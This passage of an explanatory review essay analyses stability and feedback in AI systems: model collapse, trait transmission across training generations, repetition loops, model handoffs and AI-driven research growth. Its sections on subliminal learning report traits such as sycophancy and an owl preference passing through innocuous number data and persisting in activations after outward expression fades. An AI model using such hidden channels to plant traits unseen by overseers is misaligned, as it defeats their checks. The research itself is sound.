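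This idealised loop has only one limit, so it cannot have a second stable state. The rule is linear, so the previous model's outputs influence the next model in proportion to their share of the data, whatever they contain. As r falls to zero, the limit moves continuously towards pure noise and recovery slows. Khelifa and colleagues also showed that modest training errors leave the models close to the ideal limit.

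*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), from the same group, calculates how long old errors matter. When errors are small and measured by their squares, an error made m generations ago has (1 − r)^(2m) times the weight of a new one. At r = 0.1, an error from ten generations ago still has 12 per cent of its original weight. At r = 0.5, it has about a millionth. By generation 20 of a simulation with ten-dimensional data, the outputs had scattered widely at r = 0.1, spread moderately at r = 0.5 and hardly changed at r = 0.9.

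Fresh real data may be scarce, so another approach is to keep the original data and add each generation's outputs to it. According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), several studies found that this prevents complete collapse in both simple statistical models and diffusion models.

The single-number model shows why. Suppose each generation produces a batch as large as the original dataset, and the average of each batch has a random error with variance v. If each model trains only on the latest batch, the errors add up, and the estimate's variance is 50v after 50 generations. If each model trains on the whole pool, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pool when it is added, so its error shifts the estimate by only 1/n as much. The variance is then v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65v.

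Accumulation prevents collapse but doesn't correct past errors. One faulty batch shifts the pool's average, and every later model reproduces the shifted average in its outputs, so the shift is permanent. Like Schröder's growing pool of programs, the estimated average has a slope of 1, so it is path-dependent but has no stable state to return to. If developers instead supply fresh real data each round, the estimate moves back towards the true value.

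Whether collapse can be undone also depends on whether the loop receives fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible. It says that in a language model trained only on its own text, all the probability eventually ends up on a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its original probability. Such a loop can't recover the outcomes it has lost. But when each round adds fresh real data, as in Khelifa and colleagues' loop, a collapsed model is just a large disturbance, and its influence fades.

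Reported speeds of collapse also depend on how researchers generate the data. *Break Step* (2026) fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B, a small language model, on 2,100 of its own continuations in each of three generations, restarting from the base weights each time. Variety fell quickly when the sampler replayed the same random draws in every generation. All seven checkpoints that lost variety under replay kept it when the draws were independent. The fast loss therefore came from repeating the same disturbance in each generation, whereas the usual formulas for fluctuations assume independent disturbances.

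### Carrying weights as well as data

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measured the effect of passing on weights as well as data from one generation to the next. In each generation, a language model continued 1,000 short passages of technical writing, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on a mixture of real text and these continuations. In one series, fine-tuning always started from the same base model, and in the other it started from the previous generation's weights.

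The researchers measured variety by using a fixed encoder to turn each answer into a point in a 384-dimensional space, then calculating the logarithm of a determinant that shrinks as the points move closer together. After 50 generations, the logarithm had fallen by 151 in the restarted series and by 1,537 in the series with inherited weights. Averaged over the 384 dimensions, the squared spread of the answers had shrunk by about a third in the restarted series and by about 98 per cent in the series with inherited weights.

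Most of the restarted series' 151-point drop probably came early. A straight line fitted to the series falls by only 0.94 points per generation, or 47 over the whole experiment, and a large initial drop would account for the remaining 100 or so. Restarting is a strong restoring force because each new model begins with everything the base model learned from human text.

With inherited weights, the loss of variety sped up around generation 20. Gu and colleagues attribute this to increasingly predictable outputs, which eventually removed whole kinds of answer from the training data, and they describe a "tipping point". But the settings were constant, so the acceleration doesn't show that the system passed a fold. Any self-reinforcing process speeds up as it moves away from an unstable state, even if it has only one stable state. Locating a fold would require repeating the experiment with different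 mixtures and starting points.

The effect of inherited weights is even clearer for personality traits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each generation on the previous one's output. When every generation restarted from the initial model and learned by imitation, the traits mostly held steady or faded. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs in which models trained on documents instead of chat replies.

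Traits did grow reliably in one kind of preference training. Each generation started from the latest model's weights and learned to prefer that model's answers to the initial model's. Under many settings the trait strengthened across generations, sometimes until it reached an extreme. When Roe and colleagues repeated the procedure but restarted each generation from the initial weights, growth almost disappeared. In the one configuration where it remained, it stopped after the second generation. The preferences favoured the same direction of change in both versions, but the changes could add up across generations only when the weights were inherited.

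### An owl preference across ten generations

A model can also pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. They took a model with a preference, such as one for owls, and trained other models on number sequences it wrote. These models acquired the same preference.

Their experiments covered a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the process to ten generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 90 examples that named the owl as a favourite animal. This teacher continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on those answers, used it to generate the next set of numbers, and so on. They ran three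 lineages this way.

The three teachers named an owl every time they were asked to choose an animal. The share fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation trained on numbers and was 21.1 per cent by generation ten. The untreated base model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

The first drop isn't comparable with the later ones, because the teachers learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers. From generation one to generation ten, the rate fell from 0.556 to 0.211, an average factor of (0.211/0.556)^(1/9), or about 0.90, per generation. This is a fairly high slope for a channel that carries only filtered numbers. Every generation restarted from the same base weights.

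Vo and colleagues also measured the owl preference in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a question. They calculated how far each model's activations had shifted from the base model's in the direction associated with the preference. For each lineage, they took that direction from the teachers of the other two, so that no lineage helped define the direction used to measure it. In one of the later layers, the shift was about 75 per cent of the teacher's in generation one and 57.5 per cent in generation ten, a much smaller decline than in the answers.

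When the researchers removed the system prompt, a standing instruction that had preceded every question in training, the generation-ten models gave no owl answers, but the internal shift remained on every question. Adding a generation-ten model's shift to the base model's activations made the base model name an owl in 18.9 per cent of its answers, even without the system prompt. The share of owl answers is therefore an incomplete measure of the state, like the safety scores in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

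The internal measure isn't perfectly specific either. Vo and colleagues built a decoy direction from two sets of prompts about dolphins, and the generation-ten models had also shifted along it. But adding the decoy to the base model's activations produced almost no owl answers.

In a control lineage, an untreated copy of Qwen served as the teacher. Its descendants had almost no internal shift, and adding that small shift to the base model produced no owl answers. The control ran for only two generations.

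In another lineage, which Vo and colleagues call extinguished, the teacher had the owl preference but mostly answered the number task in words, so the filter rejected nearly all of its output and too little was left to pass the trait on. Across eight teachers that all named an owl in every answer, the share of number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent, so a teacher's score did not determine the size of the next generation's training set. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three main lineages because a large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so the factor of 0.90 describes these lineages and not a typical teacher.

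### When the base model changes

Gu and colleagues' restarted series and Vo and colleagues' lineages each start every generation from the same pretrained model. A developer who pretrains each model from random weights has no such shared starting point, and subliminal learning seems to depend heavily on having one. Xie and Hu report that Cloud and colleagues did not observe subliminal learning when the teacher and student came from different base models, but Vo and colleagues say it can also occur between different base models that behave alike.

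Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. They proved that if teacher and student share their starting weights, a small step of imitation on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the objective the teacher was trained on. Roughly, the student's weights shift in the same direction as the teacher's did, so the student also picks up other behaviour the teacher learned. Two networks with unrelated random weights have no such common direction. In the unlearning experiments of Lee and colleagues, a student with random starting weights likewise did not pick up the Korean that its teacher's outputs no longer showed.

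The training method may also matter. Vo and colleagues trained a small adapter without changing Qwen's weights. They cite work by Nief and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, as they are in pretraining.

Ordinary language may transmit traits between models better than numbers do. According to Vo and colleagues, Aden-Ali and colleagues found that natural-language text can transmit a trait between different architectures, and suggest that Cloud and colleagues' attempts mostly failed because different models represent numbers differently. A new model can also learn a trait without a hidden channel, from text that openly expresses it. Nobody has measured how fast such a trait fades over many generations pretrained from scratch.

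In the single-number model, if a tenth of each model's training data came from its predecessor, the slope would be roughly 0.1, and only about 1 per cent of a disturbance would remain after two generations. That estimate may be too low for a product such as GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI generated some training data with three earlier models. It counts every example equally, but developers may use synthetic data in post-training, where a small amount can greatly change a model's behaviour.

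### Two stable outcomes at the same data mix

Khelifa and colleagues' linear loop has only one stable state. A fold requires a second stable state, and to create one, some step in the loop must give common outputs an extra advantage. Sampling at a low temperature does this. Temperature, T, controls how random a language model's choices are, and values below 1 make probable tokens even more probable.

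Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, analysed such a loop in a model that is just a list of token probabilities. If a token has probability p in one generation and the vocabulary has 50 tokens, its probability in the next is

(1 − r) × p^(1/T)/Z + r/50

where r is the share of data from outside the loop, in which all tokens are equally common, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every token has a probability of 2 per cent, the rule leaves them unchanged. A small departure from this even state is multiplied by (1 − r)/T in each generation, so the even state is stable as long as T exceeds 1 − r. At T = 1 the slope is 1 − r, the synthetic share, just as in the single-number model.

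Solving the equation with r = 0.1 gives a second stable state, in which one token dominates:

| Temperature | Generations to halve a small departure from the even state | Ridge: probability above which one token takes over | Dominant token in the collapsed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.6 | none | none |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 13% | 46% |
| 0.92 | 32 | 3.2% | 72% |
| 0.905 | 125 | 2.2% | 76% |
| 0.89 | even state unstable | – | 80% |

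If T falls slowly from 1, the even state lasts until T reaches 0.90, where one token takes over. If T then rises, the collapsed state lasts until about 0.955. This is hysteresis in the full sense, with the state stored only in the data. The table also contradicts Truong and Truong's claim that such a collapse gives no advance warning, because by their own stability calculation recovery slows without limit as T approaches 0.90. Raising T to 1 leaves only the even state, so the collapse is reversible, contrary to their description.

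They looked for the same behaviour in a small two-layer language model with a 50-token vocabulary. When 1/T was within about 3 per cent of its critical value, runs stayed as they started, whether their output was varied or collapsed. This is a divergence test in the sense of Schröder and colleagues, and it is the most direct evidence so far of two stable outcomes in such a loop. But the network is tiny, and the outside data were random tokens, not human text. The paper describes the training only as "iterative self-training", so the network's weights may also have carried over from one generation to the next.

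The evidence from larger models is only suggestive. Roe and colleagues took one of the rare cases in which sycophancy grew and ran it ten more times, with the same starting model and settings but new random seeds. Sycophancy grew in five of the repeats and held steady or faded in the other five. The runs may have diverged at random toward two stable states, but the split could also be chance, since each generation trained on only a few dozen examples. The experiment also did not establish that either outcome would last.

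The same question applies to Vo and colleagues' owl lineages. A decline towards a floor of about 23 per cent fits their ten generations slightly better than a steady decline towards zero, but the researchers consider ten generations too few to decide. Longer lineages would settle whether the floor exists, because by generation 20 the fitted curves would be at about 9 and 23 per cent. If there is a floor, the recipe has two lasting outcomes, because a lineage that starts without the preference should stay at zero. Experiments using teachers with weaker owl preferences would show whether a ridge separates the floor from zero.

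## Models running with memory, tools and long conversations

While a model runs, its weights stay fixed but its state keeps changing. The state is its context, meaning all the text available to it (instructions, the conversation so far, its reasoning and the output of its tools), plus any notes it has saved and files it has altered. A step here is a token, a reply or a round of work rather than a generation, and the network itself computes each step.

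A researcher can measure disturbance and recovery directly by copying a model's context, changing one sentence in the copy and letting the same weights continue both versions. The difference between the versions at each step shows whether the disturbance is shrinking and how fast. Repeating this with new random draws gives an average.

The context grows with every token, so it never returns to an earlier state. Recovery therefore has to mean that the recent text comes to resemble what the undisturbed copy produces.

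### Repetition loops that deepen

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they run out of space. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured how hard these loops are to leave. The main experiment gave GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small open models, 40 prompts each and always chose the most probable next token (temperature zero). For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

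At higher temperatures the model sometimes picks another token and leaves the loop. If the network scores the loop's next token Δ higher than its closest rival, the rival is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely to be picked, where T is the temperature. At low temperatures, the chance of leaving during one cycle is roughly proportional to e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is now the smallest gap in the loop. Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped networks escaped according to the same kind of law, with the noise of small batches in place of temperature. Farid estimated the gap from how escape varied with temperature, and the estimate was typically within 6 or 7 per cent of the gap measured directly.

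The gap acts as the depth of a well, which grows with each cycle because another copy of the phrase enters the context and makes the next repetition more probable. The first two columns below give Farid's median gaps for GPT-2. The other two apply the formula to the closest rival at the loop's weakest step, so they give minimum chances of leaving.

| Cycle of the loop | Gap, Δ | Chance of leaving per cycle at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 |
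|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.07% | 2.6% |

In most loops the gap levels off. These loops can last a long time, but Farid proved that the text must eventually leave them at any temperature above zero. If the gap kept growing steadily, the text might never leave. A GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, but the temperature has to drop to 0.40 for the same chance of surviving 1,024 cycles. If someone raised the temperature during a long text and then lowered it again, looping would probably stop and restart at different temperatures. That difference should shrink if the temperature changed more slowly, which would make it lag rather than hysteresis.

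Farid also tried two ways of getting GPT-2 out of loops. Starting at a temperature (T) of 0.3 and raising it whenever a loop began cut the share of texts that looped from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent were still repetitive. Going back to the loop's first token and sampling again at T = 0.5 removed every exact loop, but 91 per cent stayed repetitive. Farid's explanation is that both methods change the noise, while the context is what keeps the text repetitive. That fits the first result better than the second, because going back deletes most of the accumulated repeats. At T = 0.5, the weights seem to produce repetition readily even without those repeats. GPT-2 wrote coherent text most often at T = 0.8, in 82 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 25 per cent at 0.6 or 0.9.

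The temperature at which a loop had an even chance of lasting 16 cycles rose from 0.43 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.64 in the largest. The largest model in the loop experiments had 1 billion weights, and Farid leaves open how the wells change beyond that size. The automatic tests of coherence are also limited, because they measure repetition and surprise rather than meaning. Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, failed differently on 18 school mathematics problems at T = 0.2. It never looped exactly, but it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of space. A loop detector that looks for repeated phrases can miss this kind of failure.

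### A weak pull inside the network

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, looked for a restoring force inside the network rather than in the generated text, where Farid's wells exist. They examined the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network reads a document, and reduced them to two quantities. The first is the distance between a document's average internal representation and that of other documents, compared with the variation among the document's own tokens. The second is roughly the number of independent directions in that variation. Plotting the two quantities against each other gives a map on which a document moves one step per layer.

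Song and colleagues followed 96 long documents through eight trained models and 156 networks with random weights in their layers. In the trained models, the documents' paths entered the same small region after about a tenth of the layers and stayed there. In most of the random networks, the paths drifted towards one of two extremes. Around the centre of the region, the trained models pulled paths back in both directions of the map, while the random networks pulled them back in one direction and pushed them away in another.

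The pull is weak, however. Its estimated strength is 0.011 per layer, so a deviation would take about 63 layers to halve, and the models have only 28 to 48. Even at the upper end of the error range, 0.030, halving takes 23 layers. Song and colleagues inferred the pull from the paths of different documents, without disturbing any of them. Farid measured two smaller Pythia models and found that, during training, each layer came to amplify disturbances more in its most sensitive direction. So two averages can converge while disturbances grow elsewhere in the network.

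In Pythia-1.4B, the share of later-layer states inside the region jumped from almost none to the vast majority between training steps 256 and 512. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition. The pull rose from about zero without a comparable jump. The researchers followed training in only one direction, so the jump is not evidence of hysteresis.

### Paraphrases and conversations that end alike

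A text can also carry the whole state from one round to the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording began alternating between two versions, so each text resembled the one from two rounds earlier instead of drifting ever further from the original.

Wang and colleagues scored this resemblance from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds before. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B, which alternated less clearly, scored 0.60. The cycle persisted at higher temperatures and when the researchers disturbed the text itself. When they altered 5 per cent of a paragraph after every round, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped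 words. These figures don't give a recovery rate, because every round added a new disturbance that itself lowered the score. A single edit followed by several undisturbed rounds would show how quickly the text returns to its cycle.

The alternation continued even when four different models took turns. The text may carry the state from one model to the next, or the models may all prefer similar wordings, in which case each would move almost any text towards the same two versions. To separate these explanations, someone could give each model several differently worded versions of one sentence and see whether all the versions lead to the same cycle.

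Conversations between two copies of one model can converge too. The welfare assessment in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 discusses a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, an online guide to the model, 90 to 100 per cent of its open-ended conversations with itself reached this state. The two copies thanked each other profusely, exchanged abstract spiritual remarks and communicated in emojis. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the interviewer describes a feedback loop that appears after enough turns.

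A rate that high means that many openings lead to the same ending, but it doesn't show how stable that ending is. One could test this by interrupting a blissful exchange with an unrelated question, such as one about a spreadsheet, and seeing whether the copies drift back to bliss after answering. The tendency also seems to vary between models. *Section 5*, a summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports less spiritual behaviour in that model than in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The finding comes from a broad automated audit, so it may not apply to conversations between copies.

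### Another model's answers

Companies often change the model in the middle of a conversation, for example after an upgrade or when a provider fails. The new model then continues from replies it did not write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had nine models continue one another's conversations. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last. The researchers compared the second model's score with its score when it had written every reply itself.

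In one test, models answered ten questions about a passage that stayed in the context throughout. When a second model took over, it could have checked everything against the passage, but it sometimes stayed consistent with the first model's answers instead. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5-nano than after itself. A good predecessor could also help, and GPT-5-nano scored 4.2 points higher after Gemini 3 Flash than after itself. In a second test, where instructions accumulated over three turns, switching models changed scores by −8 to +13 points, partly because of how well the first model had already followed the earlier instructions. Of the 72 possible switches, 16 made a statistically significant difference in the first test and 18 in the second, compared with about four expected by chance.

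The second model wrote only one reply, so the experiment can't show whether the inherited influence fades. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) tested a different kind of inheritance over ten turns. A model stores intermediate results for text it has read so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The researchers converted these stored results between two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. When the smaller model used the larger one's results, its accuracy fell a further third of a point behind its usual level each turn. When the larger model used the smaller one's results, the gap widened by 1.7 points in total, because its usual accuracy rose while its accuracy with converted results stayed level. Neither gap closed or grew explosively over the ten turns.

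### Half-finished code and its transcript

Longer tasks leave behind more files and text for the next model. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) swapped models partway through 500 real software repairs. Each pair consisted of a weaker and a stronger model from the same company, either Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model always inherited the partly edited files, along with either the full transcript of the first model's work, a summary of it, or only a notice that another agent had worked on the task.

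The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed their tests, averaged over seven switching points. The scores for a model working alone differ between columns because they cover only tasks long enough for a switch.

| What the second model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full transcript | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Files and the first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
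| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Weaker model working alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model working alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

Sol finished 16.2 points below its solo score with the full transcript and 4.0 points below with only the files. About three-quarters of the shortfall therefore came from reading Luna's transcript and a quarter from Luna's edits. For Opus the shortfalls were 10.0 and 6.8 points, so most of the shortfall remained without the transcript. Errors can evidently persist in the transcript or the files, so deleting the conversation removes only part of their effect.

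The weaker models, Haiku and Luna, did about 5 points better with the stronger model's transcript than with its files alone. A developer who replaces a model but keeps its memory may therefore keep some of the old model's ability along with its mistakes.

For Claude, starting again was better than continuing. Giving Opus Haiku's full transcript cost $1.61 a task. Giving it only the original problem cost $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku, and solved more tasks. Similarly, in the penalty experiments, networks with fresh weights reached the better state far sooner than networks whose weights had collapsed. But the coding task ends when the agent submits its repair, so it is unclear whether Haiku's work misled Opus permanently or Opus would have recovered with more time. Ganz and colleagues also ran each task only once in each arrangement, so they could not measure how much the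 result varies between attempts.

Inherited work did much less harm in two other settings. In one, the user revealed the requirements a few at a time over a conversation, a format in which earlier research had found that models "get lost". When the stronger Claude model took over partway, it recovered 86 per cent of the difference between the two models' scores, compared with 47 per cent in the coding tasks. The problem isn't fully specified until the last requirement arrives, so the stronger model still had the decisive step to do. In the other setting, questions that required searching the web, the stronger GPT model recovered 96 per cent of the difference. It also needed about three fewer calls than when it started from nothing, apparently because the weaker model's search results were still useful.

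Recovery from a bad start seems to depend heavily on the information that arrives afterwards. New requirements and new evidence move the work towards a good answer regardless of what the first model did. A coding agent, by contrast, has the full problem from the start, and much of what it reads later is code that its predecessor has already changed.

### The same weights with more memory

Scaffolding also determines how much of the state survives from one action to the next. Changing the scaffolding can greatly change a model's score, even with the same weights. ARC-AGI-3, from the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize tests models in two setups. The standard setup lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter setup also preserves the model's hidden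 reasoning between requests and condenses older material when the conversation gets long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Retaining the reasoning mattered more than increasing it. With hidden reasoning switched off, the standard score was 35.2 per cent, twice the score at the "low" setting. One possible reason is that a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its working into the notes that are kept.

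The next version, GPT-6.2, shows a similar gap. ARC Prize's *Results* list it at 100 per cent in November 2026, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach that score. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Nearly 30 points of the score therefore depend on the adapter.

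Such a gap can look like a tipping point in a capability record. ARC Prize's table gives GPT-5.6 a score of 7.8 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6 almost 100 per cent in September, a rise of 92 points. But the July score comes from the standard setup, and the September score comes from one that let GPT-6 keep more of its own state. On the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7 per cent, a rise of 55 points. The other 37 points, two-fifths of the apparent jump, come from the change in setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the July score to the loss of the model's reasoning after each action, and reports that OpenAI obtained a better result by retaining that reasoning.

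## Growth models in which AI speeds up AI research

When a developer trains every model from scratch, the development process still persists from one model to the next, and AI now does part of the work in that process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This feedback from AI to AI research is the most likely source of a threshold in the development process as a whole. Most published work is about whether the feedback could cause runaway progress, which doesn't require a fold and doesn't involve one in the simplest growth model.

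### One stable growth rate

Let A be the level of AI technology, such as the efficiency of training algorithms, and let g be its growth rate. A growth rate of 0.2 a year means that A rises by about 22 per cent a year. Let R be the research input, which combines people, computing power and AI labour. Growth economists commonly assume that

g = δ R^λ A^(φ−1)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects new discoveries. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as A rises, and growth slows unless R keeps rising.

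Suppose that R grows at the rate n + κg. The n comes from outside sources such as hiring. The κg is the feedback from AI, so each 1 per cent improvement in technology adds κ per cent to the research input. Taking logarithms of the rule and differentiating gives

dg/dt = g(λn − Bg), with B = 1 − φ − λκ

The growth rate is the state variable and κ is the control parameter. While B is positive, the growth rate rises when it is below λn/B and falls when it is above, so λn/B is a stable state. The slope of the right-hand side there is λn − 2λn = −λn, so a small deviation shrinks at the rate λn, which does not depend on κ. The table uses illustrative values of λ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and n = 0.2 a year.

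| Feedback, κ | B | Stable growth per year | Time for A to double | Recovery rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 3.5 years | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.7 years | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2 | 4 months | 0.1 |

When λκ exceeds 1 − φ, which in this example means κ exceeds 1, the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research. Growth then accelerates and, in the model, becomes infinite in finite time. Recovery does not slow as κ approaches 1.

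Rewriting the equation in terms of the doubling time, D = ln 2/g, shows why this threshold is not a fold:

dD/dt = B ln 2 − λnD

This equation is linear, so it has a single stable value for each κ and no ridge. Raising κ shortens the stable doubling time, and the runaway begins when that time reaches zero. Hysteresis is also impossible, because if κ rises to 1.1 for a few years and then returns to 0.9, growth settles at 2 a year again. The level of technology, however, stays permanently higher than it would have been without the rise in κ, which is path dependence.

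The standard warning signals would be misleading here. If random shocks change growth by a certain percentage, the standard deviation of g rises tenfold between κ = 0 and κ = 0.9 because growth is ten times as fast. The variance rises a hundredfold, even though the recovery rate stays the same. Measuring the recovery rate directly would take years, because at a rate of 0.1 a year a deviation takes about seven years to halve.

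### What a delay changes

These results also assume that κ changes slowly. At any moment, a proportional deviation in growth shrinks at the rate Bg. On the steady path, g rises as fast as B falls, so this rate stays at λn. But if κ jumped from 0 to 0.9 while growth was still 0.2, the rate would drop at once from 0.1 to 0.01, and it would return to 0.1 only as growth rose towards 2.

Burtsev (2026) analyses this situation in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, giving the ratio λκ/(1 − φ) in the notation above. The effects of a small improvement fade over successive development cycles when this ratio is below 1 and compound when it is above 1. For a given speed of progress, the recovery rate falls smoothly to zero as the ratio approaches 1.

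Burtsev also includes a delay, set at six months in his simulations, between an improvement in AI and its effect on research. Adding the same delay to the growth model brings back some critical slowing down even on the steady path. The recovery rate falls from 0.095 at κ = 0.5 to 0.069 at κ = 0.9 and 0.017 at κ = 0.99. In the model, growth can speed up indefinitely but the development cycle cannot, and close to the threshold each cycle removes only a small part of a disturbance. The effect is slight unless technology roughly doubles within one cycle. The delay adds a warning signal but does not create a second stable state, so slow recovery would still not be evidence of a fold.

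Improvements may also compound across laboratories even if they would fade within each one alone. Suppose Burtsev's ratio is 0.7 within each of two laboratories, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. The ratio for the pair is then 1.1, so improvements compound. Measurements inside a single laboratory could miss this effect.

### A response that would create a fold

A fold requires research input to respond to growth along an S-shaped curve. Suppose investors mostly ignore AI while progress is slow, rush in once it passes a certain pace, and eventually run short of money or chips. Let R grow at n + s(g) instead of n + κg, with

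s(g) = 0.8/(1 + exp(−8(g − 0.6)))

With λ and φ still at 0.5, the growth rate g is steady when g = n + s(g). This is the generation map from the earlier worked example, shifted by 0.1, with the growth rate in place of the previous model's quality. The control parameter is now n, the growth of research input from outside sources.

| n | Lower stable growth | Ridge | Upper stable growth | Recovery rate at the lower state |
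|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | none | none | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.266 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.27 | none | none | 1.05 | – |

At n = 0.20, growth can settle at either 0.24 or 0.96 a year under the same conditions. An industry in the slower state leaves it when n rises past 0.267. If n then falls, fast growth lasts until n drops below 0.133. As n rises, the slower state at first recovers from disturbances more quickly, because everything in the model moves faster as growth rises. Recovery slows only near the fold at 0.267. Someone who measured recovery at n = 0.10 and again at 0.20 would therefore wrongly conclude that the threshold was getting farther away.

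More generally, for the system to have two stable growth rates under the same conditions, the runaway condition must hold over a middle range of growth rates and fail below and above it. The response must also depend on the growth rate, not just on the level of technology (A). In these models A only rises, so a feedback that strengthens at some level of A and weakens at a higher one affects the system only once, as it passes through those levels.

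Investment is a plausible source of such a response. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Automation could respond similarly if laboratories reacted to fast progress by reorganising their research around AI. It is unknown whether either response is S-shaped. Cunningham and colleagues would like, among other data, credible estimates of how financing costs respond to capability.

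### How strong is the feedback?

Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has done much of the research on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* defines this software loop to include algorithms, data and post-training. If AI does all the research and its effective labour grows in proportion to its software efficiency, κ is 1. Runaway then depends on whether the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), exceeds 1. In steady growth, this return equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate it from past trends.

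Eth and Davidson made such an estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, and concluded that an explosion was plausible even without more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares their range of 1 to 4 with other published estimates. The central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, the latter published by the research institute Epoch AI. Most of the ranges include the threshold of 1, so the estimates do not establish whether a fully automated laboratory would be above or below it.

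Tadepalli argues that describing growth with a single return leaves out a second requirement. AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it also has to take over more of the tasks that only humans can do. Otherwise, the remaining human tasks limit research output. Under his central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, automating half the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, and automating 90 per cent raises it at most about 370-fold, even with unlimited computing power.

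He expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. In another 37 per cent, only the efficiency return was too low. Tadepalli warns against treating 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from different periods. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

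His model contains the amplifying feedback but no second stable growth rate. It holds human labour and computing power fixed (n = 0), so growth declines towards zero below the threshold and accelerates for ever above it. A constant positive growth rate is possible only at the threshold.

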